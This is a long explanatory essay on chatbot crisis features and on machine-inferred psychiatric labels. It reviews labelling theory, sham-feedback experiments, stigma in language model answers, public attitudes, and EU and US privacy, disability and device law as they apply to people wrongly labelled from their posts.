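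Claude's crisis banner works on the same principle. A separate program decides when to show it, so the chatbot doesn't have to interrupt the conversation to raise the possibility of a crisis. The user can dismiss the banner for about two hours, and using or ignoring it doesn't affect the account. Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to the helplines. But a banner depends on the user to act, and it would have added little for Rottenberg, since ChatGPT had already suggested a crisis line.

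Trusted Contact involves another person, which is more acceptable because users consent while they are well enough to choose. The people most determined to hide their distress are probably the least likely to enrol. OpenAI could reach some of them by having ChatGPT suggest the feature when a user first mentions feeling low, well before any emergency.

These measures can work together if each has its own cutoff. Weak evidence would be enough for a question or a dismissible banner, while a message to a relative would need much stronger evidence, preferably including the user's answer to the question. The companies could estimate how often banners are false alarms by asking a random sample of users who see one whether it was relevant. Some people in crisis would say no, so the result would be too high, but it would be the first public estimate.

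## What a psychiatric label does to the person who gets it

A disorder label is harder to dismiss than a chatbot's crisis banner, because it can change how other people treat the person who gets it and what that person expects of themselves. Sociologists and psychologists have argued since the 1960s about how strong these effects are. Most of their evidence concerns labels given by doctors or researchers, so applying it to labels from software requires some caution.

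### Labelling theory and its critics

The American sociologist Thomas Scheff set out the original labelling theory of mental illness in 1966. He argued that people often break unwritten social rules, for instance by talking to themselves, and that most such behaviour passes, but that problems start when others call someone mentally ill. *Label matters* (Kulwicka, Rusowicz and Gasiorowska, 2025) summarises the theory's two predictions: other people treat the labelled person according to common ideas about mental illness, and the person takes on that role and builds a fairly stable identity around it. On this theory, a false positive could lead someone to fit the label. For example, Ruth's low mood would have lifted by Tuesday, but her family starts treating her as a patient and she begins to act like one.

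Critics such as the sociologist Walter Gove thought Scheff had cause and effect largely backwards. In their view, people are labelled because they are already seriously disturbed, others avoid them because of how they behave, and the label often leads to treatment that helps. If the critics are right, a mistaken label should do little lasting harm, because a healthy person has few symptoms for others to react to.

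In the 1980s Bruce Link and his colleagues developed modified labeling theory, in which a label can do harm without causing the illness. People learn early in life what society thinks of mental patients. These beliefs hardly affect them until they receive a psychiatric label themselves and start to expect rejection. They may then keep the diagnosis secret or avoid company, and lose friends, work and confidence as a result. This can happen even if nobody has rejected them. It can also happen if the label is wrong, as long as they believe it or think their employer has seen it.

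Link and three colleagues tested the critics' claim in an experiment published in 1987. Participants read about a man who had once been in hospital, either as a mental patient or for back pain. On average, the label made no difference to how much distance they wanted to keep from him, as the critics would expect. But people who thought mental patients were dangerous wanted more distance from the former mental patient, and people who didn't think so wanted less, so the two reactions cancelled out in the average.

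Other researchers have found that the label alone has an effect. Kulwicka and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read the same description of a person, but only some were told that the person had a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Those participants rated the person as more aggressive and less trustworthy than the others did.

A 1974 experiment they describe is more relevant to false positives. Psychiatrists and psychology students watched recorded interviews with a psychiatric patient and with a paid participant. Some viewers were told beforehand that both people were patients, and others that both were students. The "patient" label made the psychology students see more illness in the real patient but had no such effect on the psychiatrists. It affected both groups' ratings of the paid participant.

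This suggests that the critics' objection is weakest for the people a program misclassifies. An experienced observer can ignore the label when someone has clear symptoms, but when there are few or none, the label may make ordinary behaviour look like illness. A counsellor who meets a student because of an alert is in a similar position to the psychiatrists. Psychiatrists may well have become more careful since 1974, but school staff and relatives have less training than those psychiatrists had.

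Withdrawing a mistaken label may not undo the damage. In a 2024 study that Kulwicka and colleagues cite, people still held stigmatising attitudes towards a labelled person, and still wanted to keep their distance, after the researchers retracted the label.

### False results from a genetic test

Researchers have studied what a label does to the person who gets it by giving people false results and telling them the truth an hour or so later. The best-known experiments used sham genetic tests. Ideally, researchers would give healthy people a false label at random and follow them for years, but that would be unethical.

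Lebowitz and Ahn (2017), in *Testing Positive for a Genetic Predisposition to Depression Magnifies Retrospective Memory*, recruited American adults online, 288 for one experiment and 599 for another. The researchers' tests could be quite convincing. Yale Scientific's *Know Too Much?* describes a kit from their work in which participants rinsed with mouthwash and held a paper strip to their tongue, and the strip changed from blue to brownish green. In the 2017 experiments, Lebowitz and Ahn told participants at random that they had a raised genetic risk of depression, that they didn't, or, in some cases, that they had a raised risk of a different disorder. Everyone then rated their symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks.

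In *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder* (Kaya, Savitskaya and Bloom, 2025), people told that they were at risk of depression reported more symptoms, averaging 13.9 points compared with 11.1 for people without that result. They also scored higher than people told that they were at risk of high blood pressure, so bad news alone does not explain the difference. The symptoms they reported were from the two weeks before they got the result, so the result can only have changed what they remembered or how they described it.

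A difference of 2.8 points is small on a questionnaire whose usual version is scored out of 63, but it could move some people past the usual cutoff for mild depression, which is 14. Doctors also diagnose depression largely from what patients remember of the past two weeks. Suppose Ruth reads in a program's output on Friday that she seems depressed, and on Monday a doctor asks how she has been. If she now remembers more bad nights than she otherwise would have, the doctor may diagnose depression. That diagnosis would appear to confirm the program's label, but it would not be independent of it, because the label would have influenced what she told the doctor.

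The people who assess a patient may misremember her symptoms too. In *Effects of genetic information on memory for severity of depressive symptoms* (Ahn, Bitran and Lebowitz, 2020), participants read about one person with mild symptoms and another with more severe ones. Those who had read that the first person was genetically predisposed to depression more often misremembered the second person's severe symptoms as the first person's. Practising clinicians with master's degrees made the same error.

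A false result can also make people less hopeful. In *Blue Genes?* (2018), people with depressive symptoms felt less able to cope with them after a sham test indicated a genetic predisposition. A short explanation that genes don't determine whether someone becomes depressed eliminated this effect. But Kaya and colleagues reported that the distortion of memory persisted after a similar explanation. A careful message alongside a label might therefore prevent some of the discouragement but still leave people remembering the past fortnight as worse than it was.

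Two later studies give less cause for concern. In *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses* (Vogel, Barthel and colleagues, 2026), 76 healthy people received false genetic results and then went through a stressful mock job interview. Those told they were highly susceptible to stress were more worried and restless than the others, but their bodies did not respond more strongly, and they did not recall more stress over the previous three months. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on memory.

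*Viewing direct-to-consumer genetic test results for depression risk is psychologically well tolerated* (Berns, Dhamija and colleagues, 2025) studied customers of the testing company 23andMe whose real results showed a raised genetic risk of depression. It compared 361 people who looked at this result with 556 who did not. The change in symptom scores differed between the groups by only 0.17 points on a 24-point scale, in favour of those who looked. The 90% confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about a quarter of a point in the other direction.

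That is a precise estimate, but participants chose whether to see their report, so people who expected it to upset them could decline. 23andMe was also testing its own product. According to its account of the study, *Does Knowing You Have a Genetic Risk for Depression* (2025), the follow-up survey came up to six months after people saw the report, whereas Lebowitz and Ahn asked about symptoms during the experiment. Both findings could be right if the effect fades, but even a brief effect would matter if a doctor asked about symptoms while it lasted.

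A label inferred from text might affect people differently from a genetic result. According to *Impacts of Learning One's Own Genetic Susceptibility to Mental Disorders*, people become pessimistic and misremember their symptoms because they wrongly believe that genes define who they are and can't be changed. A label based on Ruth's posts doesn't imply anything fixed about her, so it might discourage her less. But it describes her as ill now, whereas a genetic result indicates only that she might become ill. The evidence for the label is also in her own words, so rereading the post could remind her that she meant the job, or make her wonder whether the label is right.

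### Software that tells people how they feel

Experiments with algorithms resemble automated inference of disorders from online text in one respect, because a program judges the person. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) reports a survey of 188 people and an experiment with 64. Many of those surveyed expected automatic trackers to measure their emotions objectively. In the experiment, participants saw readings from a sensor that measured the electrical activity of their skin. The researchers presented the same kind of reading to some participants as a sign that they were "alert and engaged", to others as a sign that they were "stressed", and to a control group without interpretation.

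The interpretation significantly changed how people judged their own emotions. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had access to something they did not. A skin sensor does measure something people can't observe themselves, so they had some reason to trust it. Ruth has less reason to defer to a program whose only input is what she wrote.

People may defer even then. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. A gauge on the screen moved as they typed, and the page described it as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was. In fact, each word of more than four letters moved the gauge randomly up or down, with a slight drift in one direction so that it seemed to follow a trend.

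The median participant rated the gauge's accuracy 5 out of 7 ("slightly accurate"). Several tried to test it and still believed it. One noticed that the gauge rose after "father" and "trust" and concluded that it associated family and trust with good things. Another blamed the mismatch on having given it too little input. Three participants wrote as if it could detect the real feelings behind their words.

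This experiment is the closest of the false-feedback experiments described here to a label inferred from text, because the verdict was wrong and supposedly came from the person's own writing. But it had only 12 participants, four of whom the researchers knew and used to refine the design. The gauge showed a mood and named no disorder. Participants rated its accuracy, which doesn't show that they felt worse afterwards. A moving needle would also be much easier to dismiss than the message "you may have depression".

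Springer and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a program that inferred personality from social media posts. Users could correct the program's description of them, but they hesitated to do so even when they disagreed with it. A company that offers a "this is wrong" button therefore can't assume that everyone who doesn't press it agrees with the label.

None of these experiments followed people whom a program had wrongly labelled as ill based on their own text. They make it plausible that some people would believe such a label and reinterpret the past few weeks in light of it. They don't show how many would, how long the belief would last, or whether anyone would lose a friend or a job because of the label. To find out, researchers could follow people flagged by a system already in use, give them diagnostic interviews, and compare the healthy ones with similar users the program had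 not flagged.

### A diagnosis for mild distress

An overdiagnosed person does have some trouble, and the label may be technically right. *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health* (Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024) described people with problems so borderline that readers in a pilot study were split on whether they had a disorder. Half the participants read only the description, while the other half also read that the person had a diagnosis. In one study, 261 people each read about borderline cases of depression, bipolar disorder and generalised anxiety. In the other, 684 people each read about one borderline case of post-traumatic stress disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder or binge eating disorder.

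The table gives average ratings on a five-point scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| What readers rated | Study 1, no label | Study 1, label | Study 2, no label | Study 2, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own empathy | 3.15 | 3.43* | 3.26 | 3.30 |
| Support for allowances at work, school or home | 3.30 | 3.44 | 2.44 | 2.56* |
| Need for professional treatment | 3.81 | 4.13* | 3.91 | 4.05* |
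| How lasting the problems were | 2.74 | 3.11* | 2.71 | 2.78 |
| The person's control over the problems | not measured | not measured | 3.17 | 3.01* |

Much of this is good news for someone in Ruth's position. Readers were more likely to think that a labelled person should get professional help, and were somewhat more willing to make allowances. The label did not make them less sympathetic in either study. But it also led them to think that the person had less control over the problems or was less likely to get over them, which is worrying when the problems are mild and might well have passed.

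The effects were small, and for depression the label significantly changed only the rating for treatment. In the second study, most ratings depended much more on which condition the description portrayed than on whether it came with a diagnosis. That fits the critics' view that people respond mainly to what they learn about someone's behaviour. The participants were also judging strangers from written descriptions, so the study can't show how a labelled person would feel or how a close relative would react.

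It also matters who applies the label. Kulwicka and colleagues ran three experiments, with 684, 1,526 and 1,554 participants, about a character who met the criteria for a major depressive episode. In the first, the story ended with the character, Alex, either wondering what was going on, wondering whether she had depression, hearing from a doctor that she had a medical condition, or hearing from a doctor that she had depression.

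Mentioning depression made readers think Alex was more likely to have it only when a doctor had made the diagnosis, raising their estimate from about 77 to 83 on a scale of 0 to 100. But the word also made the problem seem less medical. Readers put the chance that Alex had "some medical condition" at 77 when the doctor used that phrase and at 68 when the doctor said "depression". Part of that gap may be because the question repeated the doctor's phrase, but the researchers suggest that "depression" also reminds people of ordinary sadness.

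The pattern held across the three experiments combined, although in the third it appeared for a man called John and not for a woman called Margaret. The experiments did not include a label from a program, which falls somewhere between Alex's own suspicion and a doctor's diagnosis. People may treat such a label like a suspicion and largely ignore it, or it could carry as much weight as a doctor's opinion even though no doctor has examined the person.

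A label can also be a relief. In one interview study that Kaya and colleagues describe, patients who had felt discriminated against and ashamed of not being productive blamed themselves less after a doctor explained the biology of depression. Relatives can become more accepting too. *Consequences of a Diagnostic Label*, a review of research on physical and psychological diagnoses, lists validation and access to support among the presumed benefits, and distress and more "sick role behaviour" among the possible harms.

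But relief is not evidence that the label is right. In another study in Kaya and colleagues' review, researchers offered people their results for a gene variant then believed to raise the risk of depression after stressful events. Two-thirds asked for the result. Of these, 92% were pleased to have it and none regretted it, although people with the supposedly riskiest version were still more distressed three months later. Larger studies have since failed to support the link between such genes and depression, so the results that pleased or upset these people probably revealed very little about their own risk.

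The same could happen to Ruth. If she has been blaming herself for her bad week, being told "you may have depression" could feel kind and lead her to see a doctor. But if her job is making her miserable, it could also stop her from looking for another one.

### Stigma in language models' answers

Other software may also process the label, for instance when a chatbot stores it in a user's profile and consults it in later conversations. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore, Grabb and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of people with various named conditions. They then asked questions that sociologists have long put to the public, such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person and how likely the person was to be violent.

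The models gave more stigmatising answers about schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than about depression. Surveys of the public have found a similar ranking, and models learn from what the public writes. A mistaken label of schizophrenia could therefore affect a user more than one of depression. However, the questions were about a fictional person, and a model that answers them badly might still treat its own users well. Companies have also replaced the models in that study with newer ones. A more direct test would run the same conversation with and without a diagnosis in the user's stored profile and compare the replies.

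### Does awareness make ordinary distress look like illness?

In 2023 the psychologists Foulkes and Andrews proposed the prevalence inflation hypothesis, which holds that efforts to raise awareness of mental illness may be increasing the number of people who report it. Some of the increase would come from people recognising real symptoms that they used to overlook, which would be welcome. The rest would come from people interpreting mild or passing distress as a disorder, which could change how they see themselves and what they do. Someone who decides that her nerves before a party are an anxiety disorder may stop going to parties, and then become more anxious about them. As more people report problems, there is more reason to raise awareness, which may increase reports further.

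Software could speed this up by analyzing Ruth's posts and labeling her as depressed. When she sees a poster about depression, she has to decide for herself whether it applies to her.

Studies so far have tested separate steps of the argument. Altmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people with broader ideas of what counts as a disorder were more likely to diagnose themselves, even after the researchers controlled for distress and impairment. In another study they cite, American college students who called themselves depressed felt they had less control over their symptoms than students with equally severe symptoms who did not use the word. Both findings fit the hypothesis, but neither shows which came first. For example, students who already felt helpless may have been more inclined to think they were depressed.

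Lebowitz and Ahn's experiments establish the direction of causation for one step of the hypothesis, because the risk result was assigned at random and the people who got it then reported more symptoms. The DISCOVER trial is evidence against the hypothesis, since automated feedback made little difference to people's symptoms six months later. But most participants already suspected that they had depression, so the feedback gave them little new information, and the hypothesis is mainly about people who had not thought of themselves as ill.

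A fuller test would randomly assign some schools to start awareness lessons a year earlier than others. Researchers would need diagnostic interviews as well as questionnaires, because higher questionnaire scores could mean either that more pupils had become ill or that pupils had become more likely to describe the same feelings as symptoms.

### What people think of being profiled

Social media users have mixed feelings about software checking their posts for signs of depression. *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression* (Ford, Curlewis et al., 2019) surveyed 183 social media users in Britain, recruited partly through mental health charities. Of these, 62% had at some point had depressive symptoms bad enough to consider seeking help. The survey described a fairly gentle use, in which software would look for signs of depression in Facebook posts and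 show the writer information about available services.

Of those who answered, 60% supported the idea in general, but only 44% would consent to it for their own posts, and 15% would be comfortable with it without their explicit consent. Respondents tended to agree that it could reach people who struggle to ask for help in person, but they agreed more strongly that it might expose people as having depression. Some worried that insurers or lenders would get the results.

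Some participants expected the software to misclassify them. One had "quite a dark sense of humour" and thought it would cause false alarms. Another worked with vulnerable young people and already received irrelevant adverts because of the articles they read and shared for work. Classifiers have made these kinds of mistake, as when Ernala and colleagues' program flagged a healthy volunteer for using the words "mental health".

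The participants were uncomfortable with an algorithm analysing their posts (2.68 on a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral) and even less comfortable with a human doing it (2.25). That is awkward for designers who rely on human review to catch false alarms.

The sample was small and self-selected, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook data broke while the survey was open. People may feel differently now, or about a chatbot they chose to confide in. Smaller interview studies have found similar fears, though. In focus groups by Mikal, Hurst and Conway (2016), 26 Twitter users were fairly relaxed about researchers using public tweets to track depression in whole populations, but they saw a wrong and public label on an individual as stigmatising. For *Adult Patient Perspectives on Psychiatric Polygenic Risk Scores*, McFarland, Merner and colleagues (2026) interviewed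 29 adults with psychiatric disorders about genetic predictions. Participants hoped for better care and self-understanding but feared discrimination and self-fulfilling prophecies.

### Writing less, or writing differently

People who expect a label to count against them can avoid it by keeping quiet. Link's modified theory predicts this, since secrecy is one way people protect themselves from the rejection they expect. Twitter users raised the same fear about Samaritans Radar, and the student in Owasso actually stopped looking up anything personal on her school laptop.

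Many people post less online when they feel low, whether or not anyone is monitoring them. Of the 44 people who told Ford and colleagues how their mood affected their posting, 33 posted less when they felt very low and five posted more. Among all those asked, 23% thought a recent low mood would have shown in their public activity. These are people's own impressions, and a program might detect signs they don't notice.

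If monitoring makes people more guarded, it will change who gets flagged. Someone who dreads the label will write less about her feelings, while someone who isn't worried about it may keep joking about despair and be flagged for the jokes. If alerts fell after an operator announced the monitoring, the operator could not tell from the drop alone whether users felt better or had stopped saying how they felt.

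## The law, consent and recourse for people who never sought care

People who fear being labeled with a mental disorder can choose not to post, but only if they know that a program is analyzing what they write. Otherwise they have to rely on the law, and legislators wrote most health privacy law with doctors and patients in mind.

### A patient and a user

Suppose an American doctor diagnoses Ruth with depression. Suppose instead that she sees no doctor, and a social network's software infers depression from one of her posts. The table compares what the doctor and the network owe her.

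| Question | Doctor in the US | Social network in the US | Social network in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs her consent? | The doctor, except in some emergencies | Often nobody, beyond the terms of service; some states require more | The network, unless a narrow exception applies |
| Who must keep the secret? | The doctor, under medical privacy law | The network, under its own promises and consumer law | The network, under data protection law |
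| Who must give reasons? | The doctor, and Ruth can read her record | Usually nobody | The network, if software alone makes a significant decision |
| Who corrects mistakes? | The doctor, or Ruth adds a statement of disagreement | The network, in California and some other states | The network |
| Who answers for harm? | The doctor, to a court or licensing board | The network, if Ruth can fit her case to a general law | The network, to a regulator or court |

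Patients have less control over their diagnoses than people tend to assume. HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, lets doctors share a diagnosis for treatment or billing without asking, and refuse to change a record they consider accurate. But a patient usually knows that the diagnosis exists and who made it.

Loch, Lopes-Rocha and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies*, derive three duties from respect for a patient's autonomy. Doctors must obtain informed consent, tell patients the truth unless they prefer not to know, and keep what they hear confidential. Psychiatric illness also used to be somewhat private because a doctor needed the person to talk before confirming it, but software that infers illness from posts does not need that conversation.

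Even operators that want to explain a program's conclusions find it hard to do so. Loch and colleagues describe a program that seemed to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays but had learned to recognise images from a machine in an intensive care unit, which was mostly used on high-risk patients. They warn that doctors who can't see a program's reasoning tend to agree with it to avoid liability.

Hofmann, a physician, points out in *What Happens When an Algorithm Labels You As Mentally Ill?* that doctors may not try untested diagnostic methods on their patients. He asks why data scientists should be free to try them on large numbers of unsuspecting users.

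### European law covers a wrong guess

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, prohibits processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies. After *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, a social network would have little chance of avoiding this prohibition by arguing that Ruth's post isn't a medical record and that the label is only a guess.

A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued because the customers hadn't explicitly consented to the use of their health data. The court held that their names, addresses and orders were health data because someone could deduce a customer's health from them, even though the customer might be buying for somebody else. It added that the prohibition on processing such data applies whether or not the deduction is correct or the company was trying to learn about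 anyone's health. A healthy person falsely labelled as depressed therefore has the same protection as someone who is ill.

The judges were extending earlier rulings. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes one about officials' published declarations of interests, in which the court treated a partner's name as sensitive because it can reveal sexual orientation.

The GDPR makes an exception for information that people have "manifestly made public". Although anyone could read Ruth's post, she published a sentence about a bad week, not a diagnosis. In a case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, decided on the same day as *Lindenapotheke*, the court held that his mentioning his sexual orientation at a public event did not entitle Meta to use other data about it for advertising. The network would probably have to explain its purposes in terms Ruth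 could easily understand and then get her explicit consent, for which a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

If data become sensitive whenever someone could deduce an illness from them, this approach may cover a great deal of ordinary writing, and regulators can't police everything people write. JD Supra's *Is everything sensitive data?* raises the problem of breadth in its title.

In November 2025, a leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of EU reforms, proposed limiting the special protection to data that "directly revealed" someone's health (IAPP, *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*). Inferred labels might then have lost that protection. The European Commission dropped the change before publishing its proposal, and the head of the EU's board of data protection authorities said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved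 changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The proposal contains a new exception that would allow sensitive data to be used in developing and operating AI systems under strict conditions, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and GDPR*. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the camps in the European Parliament were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). The reform was not yet law in early December 2026, so the existing rules still applied.

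### An emotion rule that stops at the body

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning measurements of someone's body or physical behaviour. The ban therefore covers a program that infers an employee's emotions from how they type, but not one that scans the text of their messages for despair.

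The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of "emotion recognition systems" does, and the Commission applies that definition to the ban for consistency. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, which could interpret the ban more widely, but employers and schools will probably follow them for now.

The Commission refuses the medical exception to systems for detecting burnout or depression at work or in school, so the ban on emotion recognition stops a school from analysing pupils' voices for signs of depression, but not from analysing their essays. The guidelines also exclude "identifying whether a person is sick" from emotion recognition, which is hard to reconcile with treating depression detection as banned. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds it unclear whether detecting someone's mood would count as emotion recognition.

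A system outside the ban can still break other laws, including the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. Some narrower EU laws apply directly to text. Lenders may not use health data or information from social networks to assess whether a consumer can repay a loan. Under the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, delivery apps and similar platforms may not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. That rule isn't limited to biometric data, so it also covers messages.

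### American law depends on who holds the data

HIPAA applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle data for them. It generally doesn't apply to a social network or a general-purpose chatbot. If a patient sends "I can't do this any more" through her clinic's website, HIPAA protects the message, but it doesn't protect the same words if she posts them on a social network.

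Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in response to this gap, and most of it took effect in March 2024. It covers information about mental health that a company has "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data beyond what a requested service requires, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorisation to sell it. Users can ask who received their data, have it deleted, and sue under the state's consumer protection law.

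However, the act gives people no right to correct mistakes, and it doesn't protect them as employees. It also exempts government agencies and the contractors that process data for them, so the thousands of student alerts in Vancouver, Washington, probably fall outside the state's health data law. FERPA, a federal law on student records, lets parents inspect and challenge a school's records about their child, but they have to know what to ask for.

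California requires companies to include their inferences about people when those people ask for their data, and to correct inaccurate inferences on request. Illinois has barred licensed therapists since August 2025 from letting AI detect a client's emotions or mental state, but a social network that doesn't claim to provide therapy can still use AI this way.

Disability law also protects people who aren't disabled. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer with at least 15 staff may not reject someone because it regards them as having a mental impairment, even if they have none. The Act makes an exception for impairments that are both minor and expected to last six months or less. An employer might claim this exception for someone labelled as mildly depressed, but federal guidance specifically rules it out when the employer believes a worker has bipolar disorder.

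The act also restricts medical examinations of job applicants and employees. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled against Rent-A-Center, a chain that had chosen managers using a psychological questionnaire that could reveal mental disorders. Software that diagnoses applicants from their posts has a similar purpose, but a court would have to decide whether reading posts counts as an examination. Applicants can sue only if they find out why the employer turned them down.

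### When software becomes a medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. A product sold to detect depression from posts would normally qualify, and the Food and Drug Administration could require evidence that it works. The same code sold to support "student safety" might not qualify.

US medical device law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided that they can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. The exemption doesn't cover a program that reports directly to the person it assesses, or to their school or employer. Under European law, whether software counts as a medical device depends on the maker's intended purpose, which may be predicting a disease as well as diagnosing one. Software that informs diagnostic decisions generally needs approval from an independent body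 before sale there.

A program is therefore most likely to fall under medical device law if it outputs a disorder label. It is less likely to if it outputs a distress rating or a risk alert, even one that leads to a police visit. This gives companies a reason to describe their products vaguely. A disclaimer such as "not a diagnosis" costs much less than a clinical trial, but it may not be enough to avoid regulation, since regulators can also consider how a company promotes its product.

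### Advertisers, employers and insurers

The best-known case of emotional profiling became public in May 2017, when *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document written for advertisers. According to the newspaper, the document described how the company could tell from posts, photos and other activity when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it didn't offer tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data. The document is good evidence that the company analysed young people's moods and saw commercial value in the results, but it isn't evidence that advertisers reached individual teenagers on the basis of their moods.

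Advertisers have been able to buy psychiatric categories. In 2023 The Markup, a news organisation, published an analysis of about 650,000 audience segments listed by Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft, and found one for people prone to depression. For a report published the same year, Joanne Kim of Duke University contacted 37 data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, and 11 were willing to sell her data about people's mental health. Neither investigation established how much of the data came from people's writing, since brokers can also use purchases, surveys and website visits.

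Regulators have punished some companies for passing on sensitive data. In 2023 the online therapy service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of sharing users' health data with Facebook and other advertisers. The German news site netzpolitik.org reports on its page *Digitaler Omnibus* that a Microsoft subsidiary had to pay a record fine in 2026 over sensitive data from the dating app Grindr.

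The documented cases in hiring concern character more than illness. In 2018 Predictim, an American start-up, scanned babysitters' social media to rate the sitters for traits such as a bad attitude. Facebook and Twitter restricted its access after the Washington Post reported on the company.

Insurers have also looked at posts. In 2016 the British insurer Admiral planned to offer young drivers discounts based on personality traits inferred from what they wrote on Facebook, but Facebook blocked the plan. In 2009 Nathalie Blanchard, a Canadian woman on sick leave for depression, said that her insurer, Manulife, had stopped her benefits after seeing Facebook photos of her enjoying herself on holiday. Manulife said it wouldn't end a valid claim solely because of material on such sites. If her account is right, the insurer mistook an ill woman for a healthy one, which is the opposite of the mistake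 people usually fear.

Hofmann imagines a life insurer rejecting someone over the colours in her Instagram photos, or a government withdrawing someone's right to own a gun because of their tweets. These are fears, like the worry that bullies would use Samaritans Radar. None of the documented cases involves a company that diagnosed a named person from ordinary writing and then refused them a job or an insurance policy. But such a case would be hard to discover, because the person would have no reason to suspect it.

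### What researchers propose and what they report

Researchers began to set out these problems systematically fairly late. In *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States*, Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) group them into three areas: the lack of ethics committee oversight for much social media research, doubts about the validity of the data and methods, and the consequences for those affected. They name "bad or unaccountable actors" among the risks. In *Introducing ELLIPS*, Rocca, Pistilli and colleagues (2024) argue that language-based models have had little clinical value partly because their designers gave too little thought to ethics.

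In *A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research*, Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues (2023) checked 129 papers from 2013 to 2022 that predicted mental illness from social media for disclosures on 13 topics. The table gives some of the results.

| Topic | Papers that mention it |
|---|---|
| Criteria for including or excluding people | 96% |
| Whether the data were public or private | 71% |
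| Possible harms | 50% |
| An ethics board | 39% |
| Consent, including reasons for not seeking it | 24% |
| Storage of the data | 9% |
| A plan to report back to the people studied or their communities | 8% |

The topics near the top are mostly those other researchers need to repeat an experiment. A mention doesn't mean good practice. A paper counts under "ethics board" even if its authors say they didn't consult one because the posts were public. That explanation is common and generally consistent with American research rules. A team that obtained consent but didn't write about it would count as not mentioning it.

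Several papers from 2015 onwards argued that asking social media users for consent could be coercive. Ajmani and colleagues found no further justification for this claim and note that consent is normally meant to prevent coercion. They worry that later papers will repeat the argument because earlier ones used it unchallenged. Similarly, more than a third of the papers reused data that others had collected, and many of these only cited the dataset without discussing how they stored or altered the posts.

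Reporting has improved from an average of 5.3 topics per paper in 2013 to 6.8 in 2021 and 2022. Ajmani and colleagues project that the average paper will cover three-quarters of the topics by 2031, but that date depends heavily on the starting point. Between 2013 and 2022, the average rose only about half as fast as they project, and at that rate it would reach three-quarters in the late 2030s.

### A wrong label that nobody mentions

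Suppose a man called Tom works nights, posts in long bursts at four in the morning and jokes about his grand plans. A social network's software wrongly labels him bipolar. The network never tells him, but it passes the label to a data broker, and a life insurer buys it.

Requiring the network to ask for Tom's specific consent would prevent this if he refused. If he agreed to a scan of his posts for "wellbeing support", he still wouldn't know about the label and might not realise he had allowed anything more. His consent also doesn't settle whether the network can use what other people write about him. *Lindenapotheke* protects people who aren't users of a service, so his sister's agreement to a scan of her posts shouldn't allow the network to diagnose Tom from them.

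Notifying Tom would inform him, but notices could also do harm. If 1% of users were bipolar, more than nine in ten notices from the classifier in the earlier arithmetic would go to people who weren't. Some of them might start to misremember their past few weeks, as people did after sham genetic tests. It would be better to announce the scanning beforehand, let people turn it off, and offer the result to those who want it. That would respect the wish not to know, although Tom might ignore the announcement, as people ignore most privacy notices.

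Tom can't use a right to contest the label until he learns that the label exists. He would then have to show that he doesn't have bipolar disorder, which might mean paying for a psychiatric assessment and giving the network the results. Even then, the label might not count as inaccurate. The EU's data protection authorities discuss a similar problem in their 2018 guidelines on profiling, where a doctor's computer places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. They conclude that the profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if he never develops it, although he may add a statement to his record. If the network's file gives Tom a 70% probability of being bipolar, he could get a similar answer.

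Deletion works better because Tom can ask a company to erase everything without knowing what it holds. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send one deletion request to all registered data brokers through a state website, and brokers had to start acting on these requests in August. But the requests don't cover data that the network collected from Tom directly. Even if the network deleted the label, its next weekly scan could produce it again, so Tom would also need the network to stop making the inference.

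Limits on who may see or use the label would help Tom most, because they protect him even if he knows nothing about it and does nothing. If the network can't pass the label on, the insurer never sees it, and a mistaken entry in one company's system does him little damage. Someone still has to enforce the limits, but in the EU it needn't be Tom. The CJEU confirmed that national law may let a company's competitors sue over data protection breaches, and member states may also let associations act without a mandate from the people affected.

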